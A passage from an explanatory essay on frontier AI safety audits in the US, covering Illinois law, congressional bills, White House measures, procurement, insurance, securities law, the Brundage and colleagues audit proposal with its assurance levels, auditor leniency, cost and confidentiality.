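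Congress may also weaken the state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's revision of 19 November would keep state laws that give people more protection. The article also describes Lieu's own bill, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to shut down an AI system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day, about 16% of Anthropic's daily sales in the second quarter. That fine is large by the standards of the state laws, but it would follow an incident rather than an audit.

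### What the White House already does

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their models, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Yet by December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

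So an American developer may soon have an outside auditor even though no statute requires one. What it could lose by failing is less clear. The export controls of June 2026 showed that the government can force a developer to withdraw its best models at short notice, so developers have reason to take informal demands seriously. But a developer that doesn't know which result would bring a penalty cannot easily prepare for an audit, and may put its effort into good relations with the White House instead.

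Some developers say they want binding rules. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent safety tests and government power to block models that fail them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he also wants independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. If that is true, a developer will sometimes accept an expensive delay without having failed an audit, though Anthropic chose the length of this delay and can end it at any time.

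### Customers, insurers and shareholders

Governments and companies already refuse to buy software that fails certain audits, but these audits mostly cover data security. US federal agencies, for example, generally require a cloud service to pass a security assessment under a programme called FedRAMP before they use it. A private assessor often does the work, and the seller usually pays. A company that fails can lose access to a very large customer. But the assessor checks how the service protects government files and does not test whether its AI model could help someone make a weapon.

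Business customers ask suppliers for certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor for this standard checks whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them, not whether a particular model is safe to release. A developer that lost the certificate might lose some cautious customers, such as banks, but nobody has published evidence of how many.

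The US government has also used its contracts to penalize other faults in AI models. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and free of ideological bias, and to make the seller pay for removing a model that breaks those terms. The same kind of clause could apply to safety. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include safety audits in their purchasing rules, but this remains a proposal.

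Insurance is at an earlier stage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general business policies. A company that wants this cover may have to buy it separately, and the insurer can then ask for an audit. At least one start-up, the AI Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard. A rich developer can go uninsured unless a rule requires it to carry cover. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to government to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

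Shareholders have firmer rights, but these cover only what a company tells them. Under American securities law, a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for misleading investors about something important. If a developer praised its safety tests in a prospectus while hiding an audit that found them worthless, investors could sue. The law does not set a safety standard, so a developer that disclosed a terrible audit would have met its duty to investors. Those who thought the audit would hurt profits could then sell their shares.

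The Illinois audits may matter most through customers, insurers and investors, who from 2028 will be able to read at least part of an auditor's report on every large developer. They will learn more from it than from today's public safety grades, whose graders mostly cannot see inside the companies. The report could also make leaving a developer easier to justify to a board, although leaving would be no easier in practice.

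### What Brundage and colleagues propose

The most detailed plan for such audits comes from the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checks by outsiders on a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices, based on secure access to confidential information. The auditor would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and who makes decisions about safety, and would cover four kinds of risk:

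- people who deliberately misuse a model, for example for a cyberattack
- a model that does something its developer did not intend
- theft of the model or of users' data
- wider social harm, such as addiction to AI

Auditors would state which of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) each audit had reached. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the level of today's best outside assessments, as a minimum for all frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company.

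An AAL describes how thorough an audit is, not how well the company did. A company could get a very critical report at AAL-2 or a very favorable one at AAL-1, much as a long factory inspection can find more violations than a short one. A customer who mistakes the level for a grade might prefer the developer with the clean but shallow audit.

The plan relies mainly on incentives to get companies to take part. Besides the rules on insurance and government purchasing, Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give customers and investors more confidence in AI. They also suggest legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith. None of these measures sets a penalty for a bad result. The plan would probably attract developers that expect to do well, while those with the most to hide could stay out until a large customer or a law required an audit.

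The paper has 48 authors, several of whom work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, including Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the work well, but some of their employers would gain customers if the plan succeeded.

### Would the auditors be lenient?

A developer that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one. Illinois tries to prevent this by banning financial ties and payments that depend on the result. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that such rules are not enough, since the hope of more work gave auditors there a reason to be lenient. The Illinois law lacks three of the four changes in the Gujarat reform: random assignment of auditors, a central fund to pay them and independent repeat tests. It also does not limit how long an auditor can keep the same client.

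Brundage and colleagues accept that the problem is serious. They propose standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the government take away a verifier's licence.

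Supervision of this kind helps only up to a point. In 2023, more than 20 years after Congress created it, the American accounting board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. (It selects many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower.)

The government could instead assess developers itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the NSA bill, says outside organisations lack the necessary security clearances. But a government that buys AI for its army has reasons to go easy on a developer, or to punish it for something unrelated to the audit. If a regulator assigned and paid private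 auditors, developers could not choose their own auditor, and outside experts would still do the work. With so few developers, this would be easy to organise.

### Cost and secrecy

Audits also cost money and take up the time of scarce experts. For the largest developers, the fee hardly matters. If an audit cost $10 million (an invented figure), Anthropic could pay for it with about two hours of sales. A developer just above the $500 million threshold in the state laws would spend 2% of its yearly revenue, so it would have a more reasonable complaint about the fee. Delay could cost far more than the fee, especially if a release had to wait for an auditor who was busy elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues propose automating much of the routine checking and keeping deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions.

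Developers also worry that an auditor will leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. This concern is fair, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise some of the evidence so that no person outside the company sees it, though the auditor would then have to trust that system. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a shorter version.

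These precautions seem adequate for protecting secrets, since financial auditors and security testers already work under similar ones. They protect the public less well from a developer that redacts too much. Illinois could improve its law simply by letting the auditor or the attorney general decide whether each redaction is justified.

### Audits that reassure without informing

An audit can satisfy everyone and still provide little information about danger. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions. The law calls for auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the standards for frontier AI are still at an early stage. An auditor who wants to avoid an argument may therefore focus on what is easy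 to establish, such as whether the developer published its framework on time, and less on whether the framework would prevent a disaster.

Brundage and colleagues name this as one of the main dangers, warning that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". They would let auditors choose their own tests and have them state the assurance level and its limits in every report. This would help a careful reader, but most customers will see only that a developer passed its audit, and at AAL-1 much of the evidence for that pass would come from the developer itself.
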